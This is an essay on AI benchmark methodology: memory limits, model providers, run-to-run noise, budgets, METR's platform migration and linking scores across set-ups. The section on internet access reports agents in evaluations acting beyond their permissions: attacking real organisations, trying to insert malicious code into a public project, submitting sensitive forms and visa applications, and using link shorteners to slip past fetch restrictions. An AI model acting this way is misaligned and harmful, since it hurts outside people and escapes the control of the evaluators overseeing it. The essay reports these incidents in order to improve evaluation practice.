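An evaluator can keep a copy of a scaffold, but the machine the agent works on and the connection to the model are harder to hold constant. Changes in either can shift a score by several points without any sign in the published result.

### Memory limits that change the test

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had not matched the official leaderboard. Errors in its computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability, were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail.

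The cause was the way the cluster enforced the limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software takes an allocation, which it reserves for the container, and a ceiling, above which it kills the container. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended amount for both, so it would kill a container with 2 GB if its memory use rose to 2.1 GB for a moment. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

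Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits.

| Ceiling | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within chance (p = 0.40) |
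| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The error rate fell by 3.7 points between the strict setting and three times the recommended amount. The success rate rose by only about half as much, because most of the agents whose containers crashed were not on track to solve the task. Headroom up to this level mainly makes the test more reliable.

Above three times, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points. More than half of that gain must have come from attempts that had previously run to the end and failed. With more memory, agents could install large libraries, start demanding processes and run heavy test suites, which made the benchmark easier.

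The task bn-fit-modify shows how a tight memory limit can favour one model over another. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the usual Python data science libraries, which the tight limit prevents, while others write the mathematics themselves. Suppose both kinds of model succeed 80% of the time when they have enough memory. Under the tight limit, the models that install libraries score 0% and the others score 80%. Under a generous limit, both score 80%. The first result is useful to someone who must run agents on small machines, but it is misleading as a measure of statistical skill.

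The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, though its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. With ten attempts at each of 227 problems, the success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline.

Anthropic recommends specifying both the allocation and the ceiling for each task, with the gap wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. A ceiling of three times the allocation met this condition for Terminal-Bench 2.0, but other benchmarks will need their own figure.

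"Only by noise" is a weak condition, because with very few runs almost any two limits will meet it. Even Anthropic's result at three times the allocation is compatible with a real effect of a point or two. It is safer to set the largest acceptable difference beforehand, then make enough runs to rule out a larger one.

The evaluator also needs a rule for crashed attempts. If 58 of 1,000 attempts crash and 471 of the other 942 succeed, the score is 47.1% when crashes count as failures and 50% when they are left out. If 14 of the 58 would have succeeded on a better machine, the right score is 48.5%, which neither rule gives. The best solution is to fix the fault and repeat the crashed attempts. The evaluator should publish the crash rate whether or not it repeats them. When an attempt fails because the agent exceeded a limit stated in the specification, the failure should count.

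### Reaching the model

Anyone may host a model with openly available weights, so a dozen companies often sell access to the same model. Epoch AI ran five such models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each, and kept everything else the same. The scores of all five models depended on the provider.

Some of the losses came from rate limits, under which a provider refuses requests when it receives too many. Epoch retried each question up to three times and counted it as wrong if the request still failed. It chose this rule to expose unreliable providers, but it normally resolves all errors before reporting scores on its own website.

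Some of the cut-off replies came from providers whose limit on reply length was lower than advertised. The open model gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA-Diamond questions, and Epoch had to drop providers that could not support replies that long. Truncation probably does the most harm on hard questions, where models reason longest, so it can distort comparisons between models that reason briefly and those that reason at length.

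The setting for reasoning effort was lost when Epoch reached Amazon's Bedrock service through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers. This fault was harder to notice because the replies looked normal. An evaluator can catch it by sending the same few questions at low and high effort and comparing the length of the replies.

Providers served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Bugs are common when a model comes out, and hosts fix them over the following weeks, but that is when people most want scores. A model may therefore seem to improve a month after its release even though its weights have not changed.

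The request format also affects scores. Most providers accept OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so an evaluator can use it for nearly every model. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses interface, and MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench between its own interface and Chat Completions. Both companies have an interest in steering customers to their own interfaces, but the gap has a plausible cause. Chat Completions often drops the model's reasoning after each turn, so an agent has to work out again why it took its earlier steps. This effect would not show up in a test with one message and one reply, such as GPQA-Diamond.

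An evaluator should use the interface that the developer recommends, even though it will differ between companies. The developer's own service is also the natural reference for checking other hosts. An evaluator who doesn't want to send private benchmark tasks to the developer can run a public benchmark through both the developer's service and a more secure host, then use the secure host for the private tasks if the scores agree.

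Some benchmarks call a second model. Tau-bench uses one to play the customer, and other tests use one as a judge. Epoch notes that the choice of this model can have a sizeable effect, so its version, provider and settings need recording as well.

### Noise between identical runs

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation between runs of the same system ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5.

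Small differences early in a run can determine whether it succeeds. In two attempts at a Django task, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens. It then wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in the first run and "check" the source code in the second. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

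Both attempts used a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model pick the same token every time. In practice, a server adds up numbers in a different order depending on its hardware and on which requests it processes together. This slightly changes the rounding errors, which occasionally changes which token the model picks. Zero temperature can also reduce performance. In a minimal scaffold, the success rate of the model DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero.

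More runs are the remedy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two systems at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

runs of the whole benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 1.5 points, a difference of 5 points takes 2 runs per system, 2 points take 9, and 1 point takes 36. These numbers are for a benchmark of 500 tasks. With 50 tasks of the same kind, σ would be about 4.7 points, and even a 5-point difference would take 15 runs.

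Repeating a benchmark averages out only the errors that vary from run to run. If a cluster kills containers that install large libraries, the same loss will recur in every run. Conditions can also persist for hours, so it is better to spread ten runs over several days than to do them all in one evening. Anthropic's staff noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model replied more slowly when demand was high, although they did not measure the effect formally. Anthropic therefore advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agentic leaderboards until the configurations are known to match.

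The specification also has to state how many attempts a scaffold can make before submitting one answer. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt in its own training scaffold. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A scaffold that makes several attempts internally and submits the best one will score closer to 52.9%, and a reader who doesn't know this may attribute the higher score to the model.

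### Budgets in tokens, money and minutes

Most agentic benchmarks limit how much work a system may do on a task, usually in tokens, money or elapsed time. Changes in infrastructure affect each of these limits differently.

**Tokens** don't depend on price or speed, but evaluators count them in different ways. Suppose an agent takes 100 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, which ends up 100,000 tokens long. A simple scaffold sends the whole conversation again at every turn, so the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or 5.05 million. A limit of one million tokens is ten times the length of the final conversation, but it would end the run before the halfway point if it applied to every token the model reads. The clearest rule is to count the tokens the model writes, including its reasoning, across all agents.

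Token limits work less well for comparing different models. Developers split text into tokens differently, and a large model uses more computation per token than a small one. A model that reasons internally between tokens can also do much more work within the same limit.

**Money** remains a useful unit for a buyer who wants to know what $10 will achieve this year, but it is a poor unit for tracking the ability of models over time. At $5 per million tokens, $10 buys 2 million tokens, and after a tenfold fall in price it buys 20 million. A score with a fixed dollar budget could therefore rise even if the models stayed the same. A dollar budget does work well for teams, because the bill includes every helper, whichever model it runs on. An evaluator should save the token counts and the price list so that others can recalculate the cost later.

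**Wall-clock time** depends on both the speed of the model and the speed of the machine it works on. If an agent has 60 minutes for a task and must compile a program three times, at 10 minutes each, the model has 30 minutes left, enough to write 180,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second. At 1,000 tokens a second it could write 1.8 million, but it still couldn't compile the program more than six times in the hour. A faster model therefore gains much more on tasks that are mostly thinking than on tasks that are mostly waiting.

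| Limit | The model runs ten times faster | Prices fall tenfold | One agent becomes five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written tokens, added up over all agents | Same meaning | Same meaning | Same total, shared among the agents |
| Money | Same meaning | Allows ten times as much work | Same total, shared among the agents |
| Minutes | Allows up to ten times as many tokens | Same meaning | Allows up to five times as much work |

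The number of arithmetic operations would be a better measure across models. For an open-weight transformer, an evaluator can estimate this as roughly two operations per token for each weight in use. A model that uses 30 billion weights for each token would need about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations to write a million tokens, and a looped model would need more in proportion to its loops. Most commercial developers do not publish the numbers needed for this calculation. For now, total written tokens are therefore the most practical limit for comparing abilities, and money is the best one for comparing products. Time should be the main limit only when speed is part of the job, as in responding to a cyberattack in progress.

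Whichever limit the evaluator chooses, the others should be loose enough that runs rarely reach them, and the log should include all three. Saving the agent's files at several points, such as after 10%, 30% and 100% of the budget, lets later evaluators compare scores at a smaller budget. This works best if the agent isn't told its limit. An agent told it has two million tokens may spend the first 200,000 exploring, so its files at that point will score lower than those of an agent given only 200,000.

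### When internet access changes

Internet access changed more abruptly in 2026 than any other test condition. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to give agents open access in its tests of hacking ability, because a human attacker would have it and agents needed to download tools. In July, agents in ten of the 122 runs of one evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI now requires a justification for each test that uses internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing.

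Anthropic had similar trouble in its own tests. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that in October the company cut off internet access for all its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents. The tests had also led to 20 visa applications on a US government website, and Anthropic has since revised its evaluation process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

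The suspension was a sensible safety measure, but it may have made scores from before and after October incomparable. Suppose a model with internet access solves 62 of 100 tasks, including 8 for which it downloaded a software library it needed and 4 for which it found the published answer. Without internet access, its score might fall to 50. If the evaluator keeps a local copy of the libraries, the score would rise to 58. The other 4 successes shouldn't count, because they didn't show the ability the test was meant to measure.

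Evaluators can often measure the effect of a change by rerunning the old condition. When they have removed internet access because it was dangerous, they have to rely on saved logs instead. If the logs show which tasks earlier agents solved without going online, scores on those tasks should still be roughly comparable. The comparison is imperfect because a newer model might have used the internet on different tasks.

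Open web access doesn't keep test conditions constant, because websites change. Copies of benchmark answers also appear on new sites, and Epoch points out that evaluators therefore have to keep updating their lists of blocked addresses. A saved copy of the relevant pages is safer and stays the same for years. But evaluators can't use it to test whether an agent finds current information, and agents will sometimes request pages that nobody saved.

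A limit on network access also needs proper enforcement. Anthropic reported that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A firewall outside the container would be a stronger barrier than a rule inside one tool. Two evaluators could both report "restricted access" after running quite different tests.

### A specification sheet for a successor

A record of today's set-up lets someone rebuild it while the parts still exist. To build a replacement in 2030, an evaluator also needs to know what each part was for. The sheet below gives this information for a task like bn-fit-modify. The figures are invented, and the last column gives a check that a new set-up should pass.

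| Item | What the task requires | How the 2026 set-up supplies it | Check for a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | The data and the written instructions | Files in a stored Docker image | The agent receives identical files |
| Means of acting | Running programs and writing files | A shell in a Linux container | A known solution passes and a deliberately wrong one fails, 20 times out of 20 |
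| Software | Python and common statistical libraries | A local copy of the libraries, frozen on 1 March 2026 | The same versions install without errors |
| Memory | Enough to install the libraries and fit the network | 2 GB reserved; ceiling of 6 GB | Infrastructure errors below 1%; less than 1 point of difference between scores at 6 GB and 8 GB |
| Effort | Room to try several approaches | 2 million written tokens for all agents together; a 4-hour limit that few runs reach | Doubling either limit adds less than 1 point |
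| Access to the model | Complete replies, with earlier reasoning still available | The developer's recommended interface; dated snapshot; high effort; replies of up to 64,000 tokens | No cut-off replies; longer replies at high effort than at low |
| Network | No information from outside | A firewall that allows only the library copy and the scaffold's connection to the model | Requests to any other address fail |
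| Scoring | A file that describes the correct network | Hidden tests in a second container | The new tests give the same verdicts on 100 saved attempts |
| Precision | An error from chance of at most 1 point for the benchmark as a whole | Five runs of every task, on different days | A standard error of at most 1 point |

Suppose an evaluator in 2029 replaces Docker with virtual machines and tests a team of agents that writes ten times faster. The evaluator keeps the second column and writes new entries in the third. Before paying for a model, the evaluator can run the known solution, the deliberately wrong one and the saved attempts on the new machines. If the known solution fails, the fault is in the new set-up. The token limit can stay the same because it covers the whole team. The four-hour limit should be reconsidered, since the new agents will get much more done in that time.

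Some entries could go in either of the middle columns. The 6 GB ceiling is in the third column because its only purpose is to keep the machine stable. If the benchmark were meant to reward programs that use little memory, the ceiling would be part of the task and a successor would have to keep it. The benchmark's makers should settle such cases before they see any scores, because the choice can change which model wins.

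Each run also needs a log, because the sheet describes only what should happen. The log should give the dates, the provider, the exact model snapshot, the number of errors of each kind, retries, cut-off replies, tokens, cost and duration. SPEC asks for similar detail from companies that publish processor results. The log should also include peak memory use, even when nothing crashes, because it shows which tasks came close to the memory limit and so whose results would be the first to change on a different machine.

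## Running the old and new set-ups side by side

In a bridge study, an evaluator runs the same models on the same tasks in the old and new set-ups to measure how the change affects scores. This is only possible while the old set-up still works and the older models are still available, so the evaluator has to run the study before the switch is complete.

### Designing a bridge study

As with memory limits, the evaluator should first decide how large a difference would matter. If people use a benchmark to separate models that are 3 points apart, a shift of 2 points between set-ups would mislead them, but half a point would not. If the evaluator sets the limit at 1 point, the new set-up passes only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies between −1 and +1. An interval from −4 to +5 fails, even though it contains zero.

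It helps to express a shift in time horizons as days of progress. METR's latest estimate, for models since 2023, is that horizons double every 131 days. At that rate, a 10% shift equals log₂(1.1) × 131 ≈ 18 days of progress.

The models run on both set-ups should cover the whole range of ability and come from several developers. A new scaffold may lower the scores of weak models without affecting strong ones. A study of only the newest models would miss this, and later trend lines would make progress look faster than it was. Each model also needs plenty of tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, because a model that solves nearly everything in both set-ups provides little evidence of how they differ. A few very easy tasks are still worth including, since a failure on one usually points to a fault in the new set-up.

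The tasks, including their hidden tests, have to stay exactly the same. If the evaluator also wants to repair faulty tasks, the repairs should go into both versions or wait until the study is over.

It is best to change one layer at a time. An evaluator replacing both the scaffold and the container could run the old pair, then the new scaffold in the old container, then the new pair. This assigns part of the total difference to each step, but checking whether the two changes interact also requires running the old scaffold in the new container. With three layers, the step-by-step method takes four conditions and the full set takes eight, so few evaluators will run them all.

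The analysis should compare results task by task. For each task, take the success rate in the new set-up minus the rate in the old one. The average of these differences is the estimated effect, and its standard error is

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of tasks. Pairing removes the variation in difficulty between tasks, which is usually much larger than the effect of the set-up. Take 100 tasks on which a model's success rates have a standard deviation of 40 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated gives a standard error of 40 × √2 / √100, or 5.7 points. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 1.5 points, and an unpaired comparison would need about 1,400 tasks to match it. Tasks that closely resemble each other should count as a group, because whatever affects one will probably affect the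 rest.

The old and new set-ups should run during the same weeks. Reusing last year's scores for the old set-up saves money, but then a difference in scores could come from the new set-up or from anything the model's provider has changed since.

### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

In January 2026, METR moved its time-horizon measurements from Vivaria, a platform it developed in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to METR's *Vivaria architecture*, Vivaria's server builds a container from the task and agent code, starts the agent inside it, passes the agent's requests to the model and runs the scoring code. Inspect has its own agents, tools and container system, according to AISI's guide. Moving from one to the other can therefore change the prompts, tools and execution environment at the same time. METR tested the platform as a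 whole, so its results can show how much the move affects the measurements but not which of these changes is responsible.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the 50% horizons of five models on both platforms, using only the original tasks:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
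| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

Horizons grow by multiplication, so the right average of the five ratios is the geometric mean:

(0.652 × 1.054 × 0.830 × 1.344 × 0.934)^(1/5) ≈ 0.94

On average, horizons were 6% shorter in Inspect, a difference equal to less than two weeks of progress. But this average is uncertain. Leaving out GPT-4o raises the average ratio of new to old horizons from 0.94 to 1.02, and the spread of the five ratios gives a 95% interval from about 0.67 to 1.31. If other models varied as much, estimating the average to within 10% would take about 30 models. More attempts per task would reduce that number, since some of the variation between models is due to chance.

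METR observed that the horizons from its new suite and platform all fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones. This is weak reassurance because the intervals are so wide. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, gives Opus 4.5's interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so its horizon could have quadrupled without leaving the interval. Most of this width comes from which tasks are in the suite, but the comparison of platforms used the same tasks on both. METR acknowledges that the intervals overstate the variation between runs.

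METR's paired tests are more informative. For each model, METR calculated the difference in success rate between the two set-ups on every task and tested whether the average difference was zero. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. If the platform affected none of the five models, two or more would show a significant difference only about 2% of the time, so it probably affected at least one. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that they performed slightly better with Vivaria's scaffold for reasons METR did not identify.

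METR also tested for differences between the platforms on each task, across the five models. Only three tasks differed significantly, no more than chance would produce in so many tests. Success rates were higher on Vivaria for 51 tasks and higher on Inspect for 31. If each platform were equally likely to have the higher success rate on any task, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But the task results are not independent, because GPT-4o and o3 contributed to all of them and could have shifted many in the same direction. METR examined the tasks with the largest gaps and found no systematic pattern.

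Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gain in horizon but no significant difference in success rate. The two measures can differ because the test gives equal weight to every task, while the horizon depends on where a fitted curve crosses 50%. For a strong model, that point lies among the long tasks. The original suite had few of these, so a few extra successes there can lengthen the horizon considerably.

GPT-4o's loss of a third of its horizon also sounds worse than it is. With β = 1 in the time-horizon formula, a fall from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes lowers its chance of success from 50% to 39% on a 9.2-minute task and from 3.7% to 2.4% on a four-hour task. These horizons also lie in a range where task length has little to do with difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing the straight line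 between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a six-minute task is about as hard for an AI system as a nine-minute one, and raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The Vivaria horizons match the ones METR had already published, so METR probably reused earlier runs. If so, some of the differences between the set-ups may come from changes in how the providers served the models in the meantime.

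### Separating the platform from the tasks

METR changed its task suite at the same time. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, added 73 and updated 53, mainly because some descriptions were confusing, some tasks were easy to cheat on and some scoring code had errors. The new suite has 228 tasks, 102 of them unchanged. The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR has measured human times for only 5 of these and estimated the rest.

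To check the platforms again, METR ran three models on the new suite in both. Together with the earlier results, this gives all four combinations of tasks and platform:

| Horizon in minutes | Original suite, Vivaria | Original suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

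On the original suite, the three horizons were on average 17% shorter in Inspect. On the new suite they were only 5% shorter, and the whole difference comes from GPT-4o, whose horizons METR rounded to whole minutes. The earlier gap may have been partly chance, or may have come from faulty tasks that METR has since repaired or removed. Either way, the new results give little reason to worry that the platform affects these models' horizons. METR did not repeat the check with Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, the strongest of the original five.

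The figures for o3 show why all four combinations are useful. Its horizon rose by 27%, from 94 to 119 minutes. An evaluator who changed the platform first would attribute a 17% fall to the platform and a 53% rise to the tasks. One who changed the tasks first would attribute a 23% rise to the tasks and a further 3% rise to the platform. Both accounts are arithmetically correct, so a single figure for "the effect of the platform" on o3 would be misleading.

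For Opus 4.5, METR published three of the four combinations. The horizon fell from 289 to 270 minutes when the platform changed, then rose 19% to 320 minutes when the tasks changed. The comparison is even cleaner for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. METR ran it on the new tasks in Vivaria, so the platform cannot explain why its horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes.

Older models generally lost ground and newer ones gained. A GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell by 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper:

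| Models included | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.0 | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, with old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow 4.6-fold in a year if they double every 165 days, and 6.9-fold if they double every 131 days. METR attributes the change mainly to the new tasks, which it thinks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. However, that interval is an estimate of how much the result might vary with a completely new set of tasks, and almost half of the new suite was unchanged. The two estimates also used slightly different sets of models.

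The change of platform may also have contributed to the change in trend. Multiplying every horizon by 0.94 lowers the whole trend line but leaves its slope, and so the doubling time, unchanged. The doubling time can change if the platform affects older and newer models differently. A line fitted to the release dates and Vivaria horizons of the five models in METR's comparison has a doubling time of about 122 days, compared with about 105 days using the Inspect horizons. Five models are too few to rule out chance, and much of the difference comes from GPT-4o. Still, an average ratio close to 1 does not establish that a change of platform leaves a trend unaffected, so an evaluator who publishes trends should set a limit for the change in slope as well as for the average ratio.

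### The models missing from the new series

METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that already had them. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold's system for calling tools. METR skipped others because they had been far from the leading models of their time and were unlikely to affect the trend.

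Time was probably a consideration as well. METR now gives a model six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all. These could finish in a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and checks for cheating usually stretch an evaluation to one or two weeks. At that pace, testing the other 19 models one after another would have taken four to nine months.

The models without tool calls raise a more basic problem, because a bridge study cannot measure the new scaffold's effect on GPT-3 if GPT-3 does not work in it at all. METR could write a special scaffold for GPT-3, but its score would then come from a different set-up than the other models' scores. Minor adjustments are common, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page mentions that METR slightly modified its usual scaffold for o1 and o1-preview, but replacing the way a model acts is a much larger change.

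METR therefore combined the two series. It kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, used the new ones for later models, and fitted one trend line to both. The doubling time was almost identical to the original, although the points fitted a straight line slightly less closely.

This agreement is partly built in, because both lines start from the same three early points. The joined line is also accurate only if a minute on the old scale equals a minute on the new one. There is some reason to doubt this, because the horizons of two versions of GPT-4, the nearest models measured on both scales, fell by 35% and 57%. If the horizons of GPT-3 and its predecessors would have fallen too, their old values are too long for the new scale and the joined line understates growth. But they might not have fallen, because very short tasks largely determine the horizons of such weak models, and the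 tasks METR added all came from HCAST, its collection of longer tasks.

Such an error has less effect on the doubling time when the period is long. Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a doubling time of 196 days implies 12.6 doublings. If GPT-2's horizon on the new scale were half the old figure, there would be 13.6 doublings and the doubling time would be 182 days. Over two years, the same error would change the doubling time far more. A reader can therefore trust a joined line over seven years more than one over two, provided that the chart marks the join. An evaluator could also fit a relation between the old and new horizons of the shared models and use it to estimate the missing new horizons, though GPT-2's horizon is far below that of any model that could be used in the fit.

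### Preparing for the next change

METR already warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. New tasks will cause another break in the series, so METR will need more side-by-side runs to link the old results to the new ones.

The most direct precaution is to keep old models running, which is easiest with openly available weights if the evaluator also stores the serving software. Developers of closed models could keep a few withdrawn snapshots available to evaluators. But even a working copy of GPT-3 could not call tools, so it could not be tested on a set-up that requires them. Open models also tend to trail the strongest closed ones, so a collection of only open models would not link old and new scores at the top of the scale.

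When a developer announces a model's withdrawal in advance, the evaluator can run the model in the new set-up while it is still available. METR partly did this with GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, running them on the new tasks before they were withdrawn, but on the old platform. The check with three other models on the new suite supports treating those results as comparable. Early testing helps only with set-ups that exist before the model is withdrawn.

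Saved results let evaluators change the analysis without running the models again. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty for steep curves, which made the curves too shallow and lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty shortened recent horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions. METR could recalculate every model's horizon from the saved results. (The January comparison of platforms predates this correction, but the mistake affected both columns.) In the same note, METR reports that leaving out the public tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which it could also calculate from saved results.

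Outsiders can use saved results too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%.

For withdrawn models, stored results also allow a comparison on the tasks that both suites share. METR updated 53 tasks, but for 13 of them it changed only the estimate of the human time, so old attempts at those 13 remain valid. With the 102 unchanged tasks, that makes 115 on which a model from 2023 can still be compared with one from 2026. This comparison excludes all the added tasks, including the long ones that best separate the strongest models.

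With full transcripts and the agent's finished files, evaluators can also regrade a run, as in Terminal-Bench, but they can't tell what the agent would have done under other conditions. If a container ran out of memory in the tenth minute, the transcript stops there, and regrading can't show how the attempt would have continued.

If evaluators have stored the old containers and scaffolds, they can link the old and new set-ups by running new models in the old one, even when no old models are available. However, a model from 2028 may handle tools from 2024 badly, and its score would then understate its ability. If it solves nearly all the old tasks, there is too little room for the comparison to show a difference. Old software may also need to connect to an interface that the provider no longer offers.

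The remaining option is to link the set-ups through overlapping groups of models. An evaluator might run models A to E in both the 2026 and 2028 set-ups, then C to G in both the 2028 and 2030 ones. Model A never runs in the 2030 set-up, but C, D and E run in all three, so their scores can be used to place A on the 2030 scale. This assumes that the second change would have affected A's score as it affected theirs. The assumption fails for a model like GPT-3, which cannot use the later tools.

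Errors also build up along a chain of comparisons. In METR's comparison of platforms, the average ratio had a standard error of about 12%. Four changes measured with that precision would have a combined standard error of about 24% if their errors were independent, so a horizon carried across all four could be wrong by a factor of 1.6 in either direction. Small biases are harder to notice. Five changes that each shorten horizons by 6% would shorten them by 27% in total, even though each might pass a test with a 10% limit. The evaluator should therefore occasionally compare the newest set-up directly with the oldest one that still works, using whichever models can run in both.

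## Putting results from different set-ups on one scale

A bridge study shows how a new set-up changes the scores of the models tested in it. Most models on a leaderboard are never tested in one, so linking uses the results from the few that were to convert the other models' scores from the old scale to the new one.

Exam boards developed the technique because they have to keep replacing their questions, but universities expect a score of 600 to mean the same in March as in October.

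### Common test-takers and common tasks

In one design, the same people take both tests, so any difference in their results must come from the tests or from chance. A bridge study does the same with models. One advantage of using a stored open-weight model is that it doesn't change between tests, whereas a person may learn something from the first.

In the other design, two groups take different tests that share some questions, called anchors. Suppose an analyst fits the item response model separately to an old and a new version of a benchmark, and three tasks appear in both. Their difficulties are −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on the new one. If the tasks are as hard as before, values on the new scale are 1.5 higher, so a model with ability 2.7 on the new scale has ability 1.2 on the old. If the new difficulties were instead 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, the size of the units would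 differ too, and the conversion would be new = 2 × old + 2.5.

Linking results through shared anchor tasks fails if the difficulty of the anchors changes. Suppose two of ten anchor tasks leak into the training data of later models and become 2 units easier for them on the common scale. The anchors are then 0.4 units easier on average, so an analyst who assumes their difficulty is unchanged will overestimate every later model's ability by 0.4 units.

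A change of set-up, such as a tighter memory limit, may make a task harder even if its text stays the same. Shared tasks are therefore not enough to link results from two set-ups, and the evaluator also needs to run some of the same models in both.

Equating is the strictest kind of link. It requires two tests to measure the same ability with the same precision, so that no test-taker has a reason to prefer one of them. Exam boards get close by writing every version to the same detailed plan. AI benchmarks seldom meet this condition, because people usually make a new version when the old one has become too easy. Weaker links support weaker statements:

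| Kind of link | What the two tests share | AI example | What an evaluator can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | The same ability, difficulty and precision | Two random halves of a large benchmark | A score on one can replace a score on the other |
| Calibration | The same ability, but not the same difficulty or precision | Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1, if both measure the same skill | Both results belong on one scale, with different margins of error |
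| Concordance | Related abilities | SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro | Systems like these that score x on one tend to score y on the other |
| Prediction | Some correlation | GPQA-Diamond and the time horizon | The best guess for one result, given the other |

Predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its score on another, and then predicting back, doesn't return the original score. If the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, the best guess for a model 2 standard deviations above average on the first is 1.6 above average on the second. Predicting back from 1.6 gives 1.28 on the first.

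### One scale for 38 benchmarks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used models tested on more than one benchmark to link benchmarks that were not designed to fit together. They wanted a longer series of results than any single benchmark can provide, since a benchmark can't separate models that all score near zero or near the maximum. For example, GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

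Their formula treats an entire benchmark as if it were one task with a graded result:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Benchmarks can be connected through models that were tested on more than one of them. Suppose one benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and models L and M score 73% and 88% on it. Their capabilities are then 1 and 2. On a second benchmark they score 12% and 50%. M's 50% means that the second benchmark's difficulty equals M's capability, 2, and L's 12% then means that the slope must be 2. A newer model, N, is tested only on the second benchmark and scores 88%. Its capability must be 3, and the formula predicts that it would score 95% on the first benchmark.

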